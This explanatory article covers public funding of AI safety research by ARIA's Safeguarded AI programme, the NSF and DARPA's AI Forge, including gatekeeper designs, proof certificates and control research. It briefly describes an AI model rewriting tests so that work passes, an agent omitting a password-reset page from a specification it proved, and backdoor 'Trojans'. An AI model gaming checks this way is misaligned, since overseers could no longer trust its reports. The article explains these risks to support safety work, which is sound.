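# Government funding of AI safety research outside the AI safety institutes

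## How governments pay for AI safety research

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research through two kinds of public body. They set up AI safety institutes mainly to test advanced AI models. Research agencies mainly pay universities, companies and other outsiders to do research, usually across many fields. Three agencies matter most for AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, pays for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science at universities, created a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, set up AI Forge with the NSF.

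Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. It includes testing models, proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does. For example, a team might put stickers on a stop sign and measure whether a self-driving car still recognises it.

Alignment research, one part of that field, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. For example, a model asked to repair a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead, even though it may well have had the skill to repair the program. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent this, and for ways to catch it when the work is too long or too difficult for a person to check.

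Funders define alignment differently. The UK's AI Security Institute treats alignment as how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and lists "control", the oversight of systems that may be somewhat misaligned, as a separate research area. But its alignment grant fund covers both. The institute's *Our priority research areas* invites work on stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, as well as work on designing systems that don't attempt them. A sum labelled "alignment" in one budget can therefore include projects that another funder would classify differently.

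### The UK and US institutes

The UK institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside government. Ministers relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November because the heart of government needed technical expertise about AI, according to the institute's *Apply to join AISI*. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the trade association techUK, described the change as a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security.

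AISI has since changed departments as well. It used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the Prime Minister broke up in July 2026. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. Support for science went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DSIT sponsored both AISI and ARIA, so the two bodies now presumably answer to different ministers.

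The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release, advises policymakers in the UK and allied countries, and researches remedies for AI risks. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and says it is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. Grant-making is an established part of its work, but small compared with testing.

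The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In May 2025 the Trump administration was planning a new name that kept the word "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

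The institute's latest renaming followed a presidential order. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The next day, NIST revised its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, Reuters was using the institute's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The institute was almost certainly renamed within those two weeks.

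Six tasks appear on the institute's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

- developing security guidelines and helping industry to write voluntary standards;
- making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- comparing American and foreign systems;
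- looking for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinating evaluation work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- representing US interests abroad, including against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

Grants are not among the institute's listed tasks. The page mentions "collaborative research", but that need not involve payment. For example, NIST lists a cooperative research agreement between the institute and OpenMined, a non-profit. Such agreements allow a federal laboratory to share staff, equipment and facilities with a partner, but not to give it money. The latest renaming did not take grants away, since the Commerce Department's task list of June 2025, which the innovation-policy group SSTI reprinted, was nearly the same. NIST as a whole does award research grants, so the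 institute's narrower role reflects what the Commerce Department has asked it to do.

CAISSI's work has also become more closely tied to decisions about releasing models. It plays a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, and in October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

### Three ways of awarding the money

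Public funders choose research projects in several ways, and the method affects which projects get funded. For example, a university mathematician might seek £400,000 to spend two years, with two doctoral students, studying the alignment question of whether a weaker AI model can reliably catch a stronger one's mistakes. This example ignores each country's rules on who may apply.

Outside reviewers would have the most influence over a proposal to the NSF. An NSF programme officer checks the proposal and sends it to independent experts, mostly academics, who judge its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society. For most calls, they meet as a panel to compare proposals. The panel's role is formally only advisory. The programme officer writes a recommendation, a more senior official has to agree, and the grants office makes the award. The NSF aims to answer most applicants within six months.

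If the panel scored the mathematician's proposal poorly, it would usually be rejected. A proposal with good scores might still not be funded, because the programme officer also has to balance topics and stay within a budget. Since August 2025, an executive order has also required a senior political appointee, or that person's delegate, to review discretionary grants before a federal agency issues them.

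DARPA funds research through program managers, whom it hires for a few years. A program manager first persuades the agency's leaders to approve a programme with a technical goal, a budget and an end date, then publishes a call for proposals. A mathematician with a good idea for using weak models to check strong ones has little to apply for unless a current programme covers that topic. Government experts assess each proposal against the published criteria, and the program manager recommends what to fund without needing approval from a panel of academics. The process generally takes months, although DARPA has run a fast track for small AI projects, called AI Exploration, that aimed to go from call to contract in 90 days.

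DARPA can stop funding a project after awarding the contract. The agency usually divides projects into phases, and a team that misses its milestones may get nothing for the next phase. DARPA's leaders can also end a whole programme, including projects that are going well.

ARIA follows the same pattern with British terminology. A programme director publishes an argument for a line of research, designs a programme around it and selects the teams, consulting outside experts where it seems useful. ARIA's leadership approves the programme and its budget, and the timetable varies between funding calls. The resemblance to DARPA is deliberate. The law firm Marks & Clerk called ARIA the UK's "very own version of DARPA" in *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light*, and ministers' first choice as chief executive was DARPA's deputy director, who withdrew before starting.

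A mathematician applying to the AI Security Institute (AISI) would deal with people who work on AI safety themselves. AISI's main grant fund for this field, the Alignment Project, has a two-stage application process. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, which AISI assesses for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then work with AISI's staff on the plan, the budget and the "theory of change", meaning the argument for how the research would reduce risk. According to AISI, expert reviewers and a moderation board judge the full proposals. In the 2025 round, applicants could expect a decision three to five weeks after the full application, according to the timetable in AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

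The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned for applications to its earlier Challenge Fund to take roughly two months, compared with about six at the NSF. It allowed two to four weeks for the first stage, about two weeks for the applicant to finish the full proposal with a "Research Sponsor" from AISI, and up to four weeks for the decision. A large round can take longer than planned. AISI's staff could reject the mathematician's proposal at the first stage, or the reviewers and the board could reject it later. Ministers could also close the fund, because they provide AISI's entire budget.

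Each method has a weakness. A panel prevents one official's taste from deciding an application, but it may turn down an unusual idea that two reviewers love and a third thinks is hopeless. A programme director can back that idea, but can also build an entire programme on a mistaken bet. AISI's researchers know what current models do because they have tested them before release, and they can improve a proposal that might otherwise be rejected. But they also help shape the work they choose, so their view of the problem influences both the proposals and the selection.

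### What protects ARIA from ministers

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA the freedom to support risky research. Section 1 makes ARIA a body corporate, a legal person separate from any government department. According to the official commentary on the Act, ARIA may do research itself or commission and support others to do it. Section 3 lets it give particular weight to the large potential benefits of research with a high risk of failure, so a failed project is not in itself evidence that ARIA has neglected its duties.

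The more important protection is that the Act gives ministers no general power to direct ARIA's research, so a minister who simply dislikes an alignment project cannot legally order ARIA to stop it. Section 5 allows the Secretary of State to give ARIA binding directions where national security makes them necessary or expedient. Section 8 allows ministers to dissolve the agency, but only once ten years have passed since the Act became law in February 2022.

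Ministers also influence ARIA by appointing its chair and funding it through grants, to which section 4 lets them attach conditions, including repayment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) sets out working rules that have no legal force of their own but that both sides agreed to follow. While the bill was before Parliament, the law firm Mills & Reeve warned that the national security powers could compromise the agency's independence. That worry seems fair for AI in particular, because a minister could connect much AI research to national security.

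ARIA's independence comes with less openness. Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand documents from most public bodies. Several MPs objected, according to a House of Lords briefing. Outsiders who want to know why ARIA chose one team over another or dropped a project depend largely on what the agency decides to publish.

AISI has no comparable statute. Its government web page, *AI Security Institute*, describes it as "part of the Cabinet Office". A Prime Minister can move it, rename it or change its mission without asking Parliament, as the past two years have shown.

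### Smaller public funders

Many other public bodies pay for some work in this area. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) lists 11 of 21 US federal bodies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, as reporting activity on the safety and security of AI systems. That category is much broader than alignment, and the council's table does not distinguish large programmes from very small ones.

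The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has paid for work on detecting "Trojans", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a particular input appears. The UK's AI Security Institute lists UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of the country's research councils, among the backers of the Alignment Project. UKRI also partnered with the institute on an £8.5 million grant scheme, announced in May 2024, for research on the risks AI poses to society's wider systems.

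The AI Security Institute names the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation with government funding, as another backer. CIFAR also runs the academic research programme of Canada's own AI safety institute, which the Canadian government launched in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, supports the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies. Horizon Europe's total budget for 2021 to 2027 is more than €90 billion, but that covers every field of research.

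### The dispute over who should pay

ARIA backs the Alignment Project, so agencies and institutes can pool their money. They still compete for public funds and for the same few specialists. People who want governments to spend more on alignment disagree about whether the institutes should fund the research or whether governments should leave it to agencies that pay for science in general. The case for the institutes rests on their staff and their access to unreleased models. The agencies have long experience of running grants, and ARIA at least has legal protection from changes in political mood. Grant-making is not among the US institute's tasks, so it would need a new assignment before it could do what AISI does.

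## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that uses mathematical proof to make AI safe to rely on. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI systems are trustworthy. Dalrymple designed the programme around that idea and gave up a central part of it in late 2025. A colleague, Nora Ammann, now runs the programme and has shifted its focus towards cybersecurity.

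### The original case for a gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that the two usual ways of checking an AI model can reveal problems but can't show there are none. In an evaluation, testers put a limited set of questions to the model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to make it misbehave. Both leave gaps, because users may phrase a request in a way nobody tried or build the model into software that calls it thousands of times. For example, a bank might test a model on 10,000 customer questions without finding a bad answer, but still know little about how it would answer a question that a fraudster carefully designed to cause trouble.

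Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every situation within a defined range, including situations nobody had tested. ARIA compared this to the safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Few researchers were working on such guarantees for AI, and most in the field considered them impossible, or too slow and expensive to compete with ordinary AI.

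Dalrymple's solution was a "gatekeeper". An AI system would act on the world only through a safeguard that checked its output against a model of the world and a safety specification. For an AI system that balances a power grid, the gatekeeper would need three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the grid behaves, including changes in demand and equipment failures;
- a specification, which sets out in numbers what counts as safe enough;
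- a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies that the system meets the specification.

One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

AI would do much of the work. Some models would help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Another model would search for certificates. A training process would turn a powerful model into a controller simple enough to verify. A small program that researchers had proved correct would make the final check, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found the certificate.

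The gatekeeper could also work while the system is running. In one design Dalrymple cited, a verifier checks before every action that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues, describes a broader family of such designs, called "guaranteed safe AI". Each combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof others can check.

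Dalrymple also hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theory model, rivals have reason to agree if the wait is short and the restricted systems earn enough in the meantime. The targets were a wait of less than 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

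### How a certificate works

Suppose an AI system runs a machine whose faults have a level from 0 to 6. A fault starts at level 2. At each step, its level rises by 1 with probability 0.2 and falls by 1 with probability 0.8. The fault is over at level 0, and the machine is dangerous at level 6. The specification requires the probability of reaching level 6 to be below 0.5%.

An AI model searching for a certificate might propose this formula, which gives every level x a score:

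V(x) = 0.25^(6 − x)

The danger level scores 1, and each level below it scores a quarter of the one above. The starting level therefore scores 1/256.

The checker has to confirm that the score is never negative, that it equals 1 at the danger level and that it does not grow on average. From level 2, the next score is 1/64 with probability 0.2 and 1/1,024 with probability 0.8, which averages to 1/256, the score at level 2. The average next score equals the current score at every level where the fault is still active, because a rise multiplies the score by 4, a fall divides it by 4, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

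If the score doesn't grow on average, its average when the fault ends can't be more than 1/256. A fault that ends in danger has a score of 1, so at most one fault in 256, or about 0.39%, can end that way. The exact risk is slightly lower, 0.37%, because faults that end safely also have a small score, 1/4,096.

Mathematicians call a formula of this kind a supermartingale. A power grid has far too many possible states for anyone to guess a suitable formula, so researchers train neural networks to find one. Checking the formula can still take much less computation than finding it.

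But the certificate's guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the real machine. If the true probability of a rise is 0.4 and not 0.2, the machine becomes dangerous in 12% of cases, about 30 times the proven limit, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA itself accepted a version of this objection: a specification may be incomplete, the people who write it may overlook real ways of attacking a system, and other assumptions may fail once the system is in use. ARIA's answer is to pay an independent red team to attack the verified software.

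Dalrymple had earlier proposed two other safeguards. People would audit the world model, and a monitor would compare it with incoming data during use. In the example, the monitor would detect over many faults that the level was rising in about 40 steps out of 100, not 20. Detection might come too late for the first few faults, since a fault can go from level 2 to level 6 in four steps.

Engineers can also include their uncertainty in the model, which Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling language to allow. If they know only that the probability of a rise is at most 0.4, they need a certificate that holds for every probability up to 0.4. The formula (2/3)^(6 − x) does, but it shows only that the risk is at most about 20%. The machine would then fail its specification, and the engineers would have to measure the probability more precisely or change the machine.

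### What ARIA paid for

ARIA divided the programme into three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. The two large sums made public are £18 million for machine learning, which ARIA later moved to tools, and £20 million for cybersecurity. The £20 million probably comes out of the £59 million, which would leave about £39 million for everything else.

| Part of the programme | Projects or teams | What became of it |
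|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | 15 active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
| Social and legal questions | 6 teams | Part of the tools work |
| Machine learning | Up to 5 teams, to write proposals for an £18m award | Cancelled in 2025 |
| First applications | 9 teams | Second phase dropped in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 projects | Selected in 2026, with the call still open |

Most of the theory researchers funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme specialise in abstract mathematics and computer science. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, because the programme needs to combine models of very different systems. Others work directly on certificates, such as Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, who leads a project on supermartingales. The theory grants are fairly small by ARIA's standards. The University of Oxford reported just over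 £1 million for three projects.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI page lists six teams working on social and legal questions, which include economists, lawyers and philosophers. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's views of acceptable risk into one specification. A team at Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany works on verifying an AI system's safety without revealing private information.

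Nine application teams began work on uses such as power grids and supply chains, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. This is useful preparation, but it is far from a working AI system with a safety guarantee.

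The £18 million machine-learning award would have been the programme's largest. ARIA wanted one non-profit organisation to build the AI models that write world models and find certificates. The organisation had to be based in the UK and have excellent cybersecurity and a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity. These conditions reflected the danger that a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also help someone with a harmful one. Dalrymple therefore wanted the organisation to keep most of its methods secret.

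### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, close to the application deadline. Dalrymple described the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). When Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would probably not select any applicants, the technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop. Dalrymple agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

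Dalrymple's main reason was that AI had improved faster than expected. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded Dalrymple's forecasts, as had their results in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the skills that the £18 million was meant to produce, so a small British organisation would have spent the money catching up with them.

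This argument was reasonable for the search for proofs, where AI companies were already making rapid progress, but weaker for training controllers simple enough to verify, which AI companies have less commercial reason to do. ARIA also acted late for the applicants, after it had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for an award it never made.

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its original applications work, which would have tested gatekeepers in physical systems such as power grids, but it let the existing projects finish. In explaining the decision on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, openly available. The gatekeeper plan was more persuasive while that hypothesis held. If only a few companies control dangerous models,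 they can agree to release them behind safeguards, but an attacker who can download a powerful model doesn't need the safeguarded version.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the overall change. AI had advanced faster than Dalrymple's thesis assumed, and the world had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. The second reason led Ammann to drop most of the original political plan. The revised programme aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI by giving people tools to build software and infrastructure that attackers can't easily break.

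Dalrymple became the programme's Technical Advisor, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start as Technical Specialist, became Programme Director. ARIA left the existing contracts for tools unchanged, but under Ammann the tools have a wider purpose. Teams are building open-source software that lets many AI agents write models and proofs at the same time and lets people inspect the specifications behind them.

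ARIA's way of working let it drop an £18 million award within days of a conversation, which a panel of academics would have found hard to do. Continuing would probably have wasted much of the money. But a few people at ARIA made the decision, and the public account of their reasoning comes almost entirely from ARIA.

### The turn to cybersecurity

The new direction builds on DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its teams built vehicle software with mathematically verified parts, including seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Expert attackers then tried to break into the vehicles, including a helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple was already citing HACMS as a model before she took over.

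Verified software remained rare after HACMS because proofs took too much expert labour. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4 took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. ARIA thinks AI can now do most of this work. It cited a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, who gave standard AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, but on only 27% in Lean, a more demanding proof language. Models have improved considerably since then.

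Certificates also suit software better than power grids. A program's code determines exactly what the program does, so engineers don't have to estimate probabilities like the 0.2 in the fault example. They still have to specify what the program should do, and they have to make assumptions about the layers beneath it, such as the chip and the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. A fault in either can make a program behave incorrectly even if engineers have proved its code correct.

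Proofs also cannot stop a criminal from persuading an employee to reveal a password. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers. By that estimate, even perfectly verified software would leave most of the cost untouched, but the share it could prevent might still exceed a trillion pounds a year worldwide. Estimates of the cost of cybercrime are very rough.

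ARIA opened its £20 million funding call in May 2026. It planned to pay three to six Blue Teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified software, and one Red Team £2–3 million to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, a Blue Team builds and verifies software for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for one week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target.

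One of ARIA's suggested targets is SSH, the standard system administrators use to log in to remote servers. A Blue Team could prove that no message from an outsider can make the login software behave in a way its specification forbids. The Red Team would then look for anything the specification left out. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that others can look too.

By October 2026 ARIA had chosen eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. That is more than ARIA had planned, and eight Blue Teams at the advertised sums would cost £20–28 million, at least the whole budget. Yet ARIA is still accepting applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave a cut-off of 31 October for the next batch, and in early December ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page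 promised further dates. ARIA has presumably made some smaller awards or found more money.

The first projects were to start on 1 September, so their first attack week would have fallen in October. ARIA's descriptions of the projects cover their aims but not yet their results. The programme's output so far is mostly theory, early tools and studies of possible applications. By the end of November 2027, when the cybersecurity projects finish, the Red Team's reports should give much better evidence of whether the programme's approach has worked.

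### Whether this is alignment research

Most of Safeguarded AI is technical AI safety research but not alignment research, because it checks what a model produces without trying to change the model's aims. The original gatekeeper was closer to what AISI calls control, because it was meant to limit the harm from an AI system regardless of the system's aims. The cybersecurity projects are even further from alignment research, except where they help contain AI agents.

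A few of ARIA's grants are closer to alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, led a theory project on the mathematics of learning and AI safety. It had closed by August 2026. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, leads a project on AI systems that follow the law.

The tools could also help alignment indirectly. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them in training. Cheating on a proof is harder than cheating on a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

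A system that passes the proof checker can still be insecure, because someone has to write the specification and can leave something out. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to write both a login system and its specification. The agent specifies that nobody can log in with a wrong password, and proves it. But the specification omits the password reset page, which lets anyone take over an account. The checker accepts the proof even though the system is insecure. A careful engineer would probably notice the omission in a two-page specification, but might miss it in thousands of pages written by agents working much faster than people can read.

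Ammann is funding teams to develop better ways for people to audit specifications, but accepts that the benefit from using AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". One of the thesis's open questions is whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Safeguarded AI spends little on keeping them steerable, and ARIA supports that work separately through the Alignment Project.

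## The National Science Foundation and DARPA programmes

The NSF and DARPA have given different reasons for paying universities to work on AI safety. In 2023 the NSF was concerned that engineers were putting machine learning into medicine, criminal justice and vehicles without a rigorous way to show that it would behave safely in unfamiliar conditions. It issued a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), to create a community of researchers who could both build machine learning systems and reason about their safety.

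DARPA announced AI Forge in June 2026 and argues that AI companies neglect problems that matter for national security but bring no quick profit. Universities can't easily solve these problems alone because they lack the companies' largest models and computing power. In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), Matthew Marge, the program's manager, described research that needs both companies and universities as "difficult to pursue in either environment alone".

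### What "safe" had to mean

The NSF published its call, NSF 23-562, in February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million over two annual rounds, with two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-making organisation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the NSF to pass on to researchers, but its staff could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

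Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, not just for its machine-learning part. They also had to state the conditions under which the system would be safe, offer a technique for measuring how safe it was, and plan a rigorous test of that technique. For example, a team working on a delivery robot might promise that on dry pavement, at up to two metres per second, the robot would stop at least half a metre from a pedestrian in 99.99% of encounters. Promising only that its software would recognise more pedestrians would not be enough. The team would also have to show how it had arrived at the 99.99% figure.

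This standard was looser than the one Dalrymple later set at ARIA. The NSF accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible", so it allowed evidence from realistic tests as well as mathematical proof. It offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones, which had to include experiments on a real system.

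Alignment research was eligible. The NSF's examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which covers a model that rewrites a program's tests instead of fixing the program. But the NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. For example, a team could study whether a car recognises a stop sign in fog, but not one that an attacker has covered in stickers.

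### What the NSF bought

The NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023. Judging by the NSF's short summaries, five mainly concern robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines, two concern generative AI, and one concerns power grids. The other three develop general methods, such as ways to detect when a system's input is unlike anything in its training data.

One of the vehicle projects, CRASH at the University of Virginia, looks for rare failures in self-driving software. Suppose the software fails only when a cyclist swerves just as low sun blinds the camera, and this happens once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives a million test miles has about a 90% chance of never encountering the problem. The team instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to create realistic situations that make the software fail. The researchers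 then improve the software so that it doesn't fail the same way again.

Harvard University's project is much closer to alignment research. Its researchers set out to develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances that the systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. The other generative AI project, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, develops algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on a model's output.

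The NSF's rules probably help explain why robots and vehicles outnumbered language models. A team can define safety for a car as a minimum distance from pedestrians and measure it in a simulator. There is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The call also came out only three months after ChatGPT launched, when many academics working on safety guarantees were studying machines that move. Open Philanthropy made its grant because of potential risks from advanced AI, so it may have hoped for more than two directly relevant projects out of 11, although some of the general methods could also apply to language models.

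Applications for the second round closed in January 2024. If the NSF spent the $10 million it had planned for that round, the programme cost about $21 million in total. Even at $10 million a year, the programme was small compared with the more than $700 million that the NSF says it invests in AI each year.

The NSF planned only two rounds of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and has since archived the call. AI Forge is the nearest thing to a replacement, although the NSF's announcement of it doesn't mention the earlier programme. AI Forge covers defence against adversaries, which the earlier programme excluded, but its purpose is national security. The NSF's computer science directorate ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, while the NSF's spokesperson for AI Forge heads the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships.

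### DARPA's earlier programmes and the Action Plan

DARPA funded work on understandable and robust AI well before AI Forge. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid teams to build systems that could explain their decisions and to test whether the explanations helped users. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, began around 2020 and developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as an altered stop sign. In 2026 DARPA started CLARA, which aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can check how a system reached its conclusions.

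AI Forge came from a line in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration directed DARPA to lead a programme with the NSF and the US institute "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It wanted safety research mainly so that the government could use AI more. It argued that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

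Some AI policy researchers had been asking for such federal funding. A few weeks earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had argued that government and business needed confidence that AI was reliable and secure, which would take research. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the DARPA programme and hoped it would also cover problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between many AI agents. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was undermining its own AI strategy by gutting the NSF.

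### How AI Forge works

DARPA and its partners began with a workshop in January 2026, where they asked eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies what they needed. DARPA used the results in *AI Forge*, a research plan published that June. The plan sets out 15 "challenges", five each in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA intends to update the list every six months.

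On the same day, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. Each university had three weeks to send a single response, approved by a senior official such as the provost. DARPA also asked whether each university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days, because it wanted projects to start quickly, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026). It received nearly 130 responses.

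Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the funding. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, by the company that operates the programme's website, describes the process:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the universities that have joined the programme's forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council selects some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
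4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The winners carry out a 12-month research project, called a Project Venture, and demonstrate the results to the council.

The limit of one abstract per university could exclude good ideas before anyone at DARPA sees them. A large university might have five groups working on interpretability and several more on robustness, but it can submit only one abstract per cycle. The limit keeps the number of abstracts manageable and gives smaller universities a better chance, but it also leaves much of the selection to university administrators, who may know little about AI safety.

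In June DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million, including the university's overheads. At a university that adds 50% to direct costs for overheads, that would leave $1 million for research. Teams also estimate how much cloud computing and model access they need, but leave those costs out of the main budget total. Support for computing and model access could greatly help academics who can't otherwise afford to experiment on the largest systems.

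A Project Venture lasts only a year, however, while an NSF award can last up to four. This favours groups that already have a promising method and the staff to develop it. A professor who had to recruit a doctoral student and start from scratch would struggle to have much to show after 12 months.

Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign nationals can work on it, but they need government approval before the pitch stage. Many doctoral students in computer science at US universities come from abroad, so the approval requirement will affect many teams.

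The results should be much more open than the teams. GovSignals tells researchers to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify it. Hospitals, small companies, foreign AI developers and other countries' armed forces can therefore all benefit from research that the military wanted.

DARPA had announced no Project Ventures by late November 2026. Applications for the first cycle had closed by late August, when the website's counter showed zero active projects. Riverside Research may be negotiating subcontracts, but AI Forge has no published research to judge it by.

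The second cycle has nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Assurance means gathering enough evidence to justify trusting a system for a particular task and continuing to trust it as conditions change. One of the two assurance challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. This is also a central problem in alignment research, and DARPA included a version of it under interpretability in the first cycle.

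### An interpretability challenge

The first interpretability challenge is to find out what causes a model's decisions, not just what tends to accompany them. Suppose an analyst uses a model to label vehicles in aerial photographs as military or civilian. Researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model that appears for 190 of the 200 photographs it labels "military", but seldom for the others. The pattern seems to represent sandy ground. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses the ground to decide.

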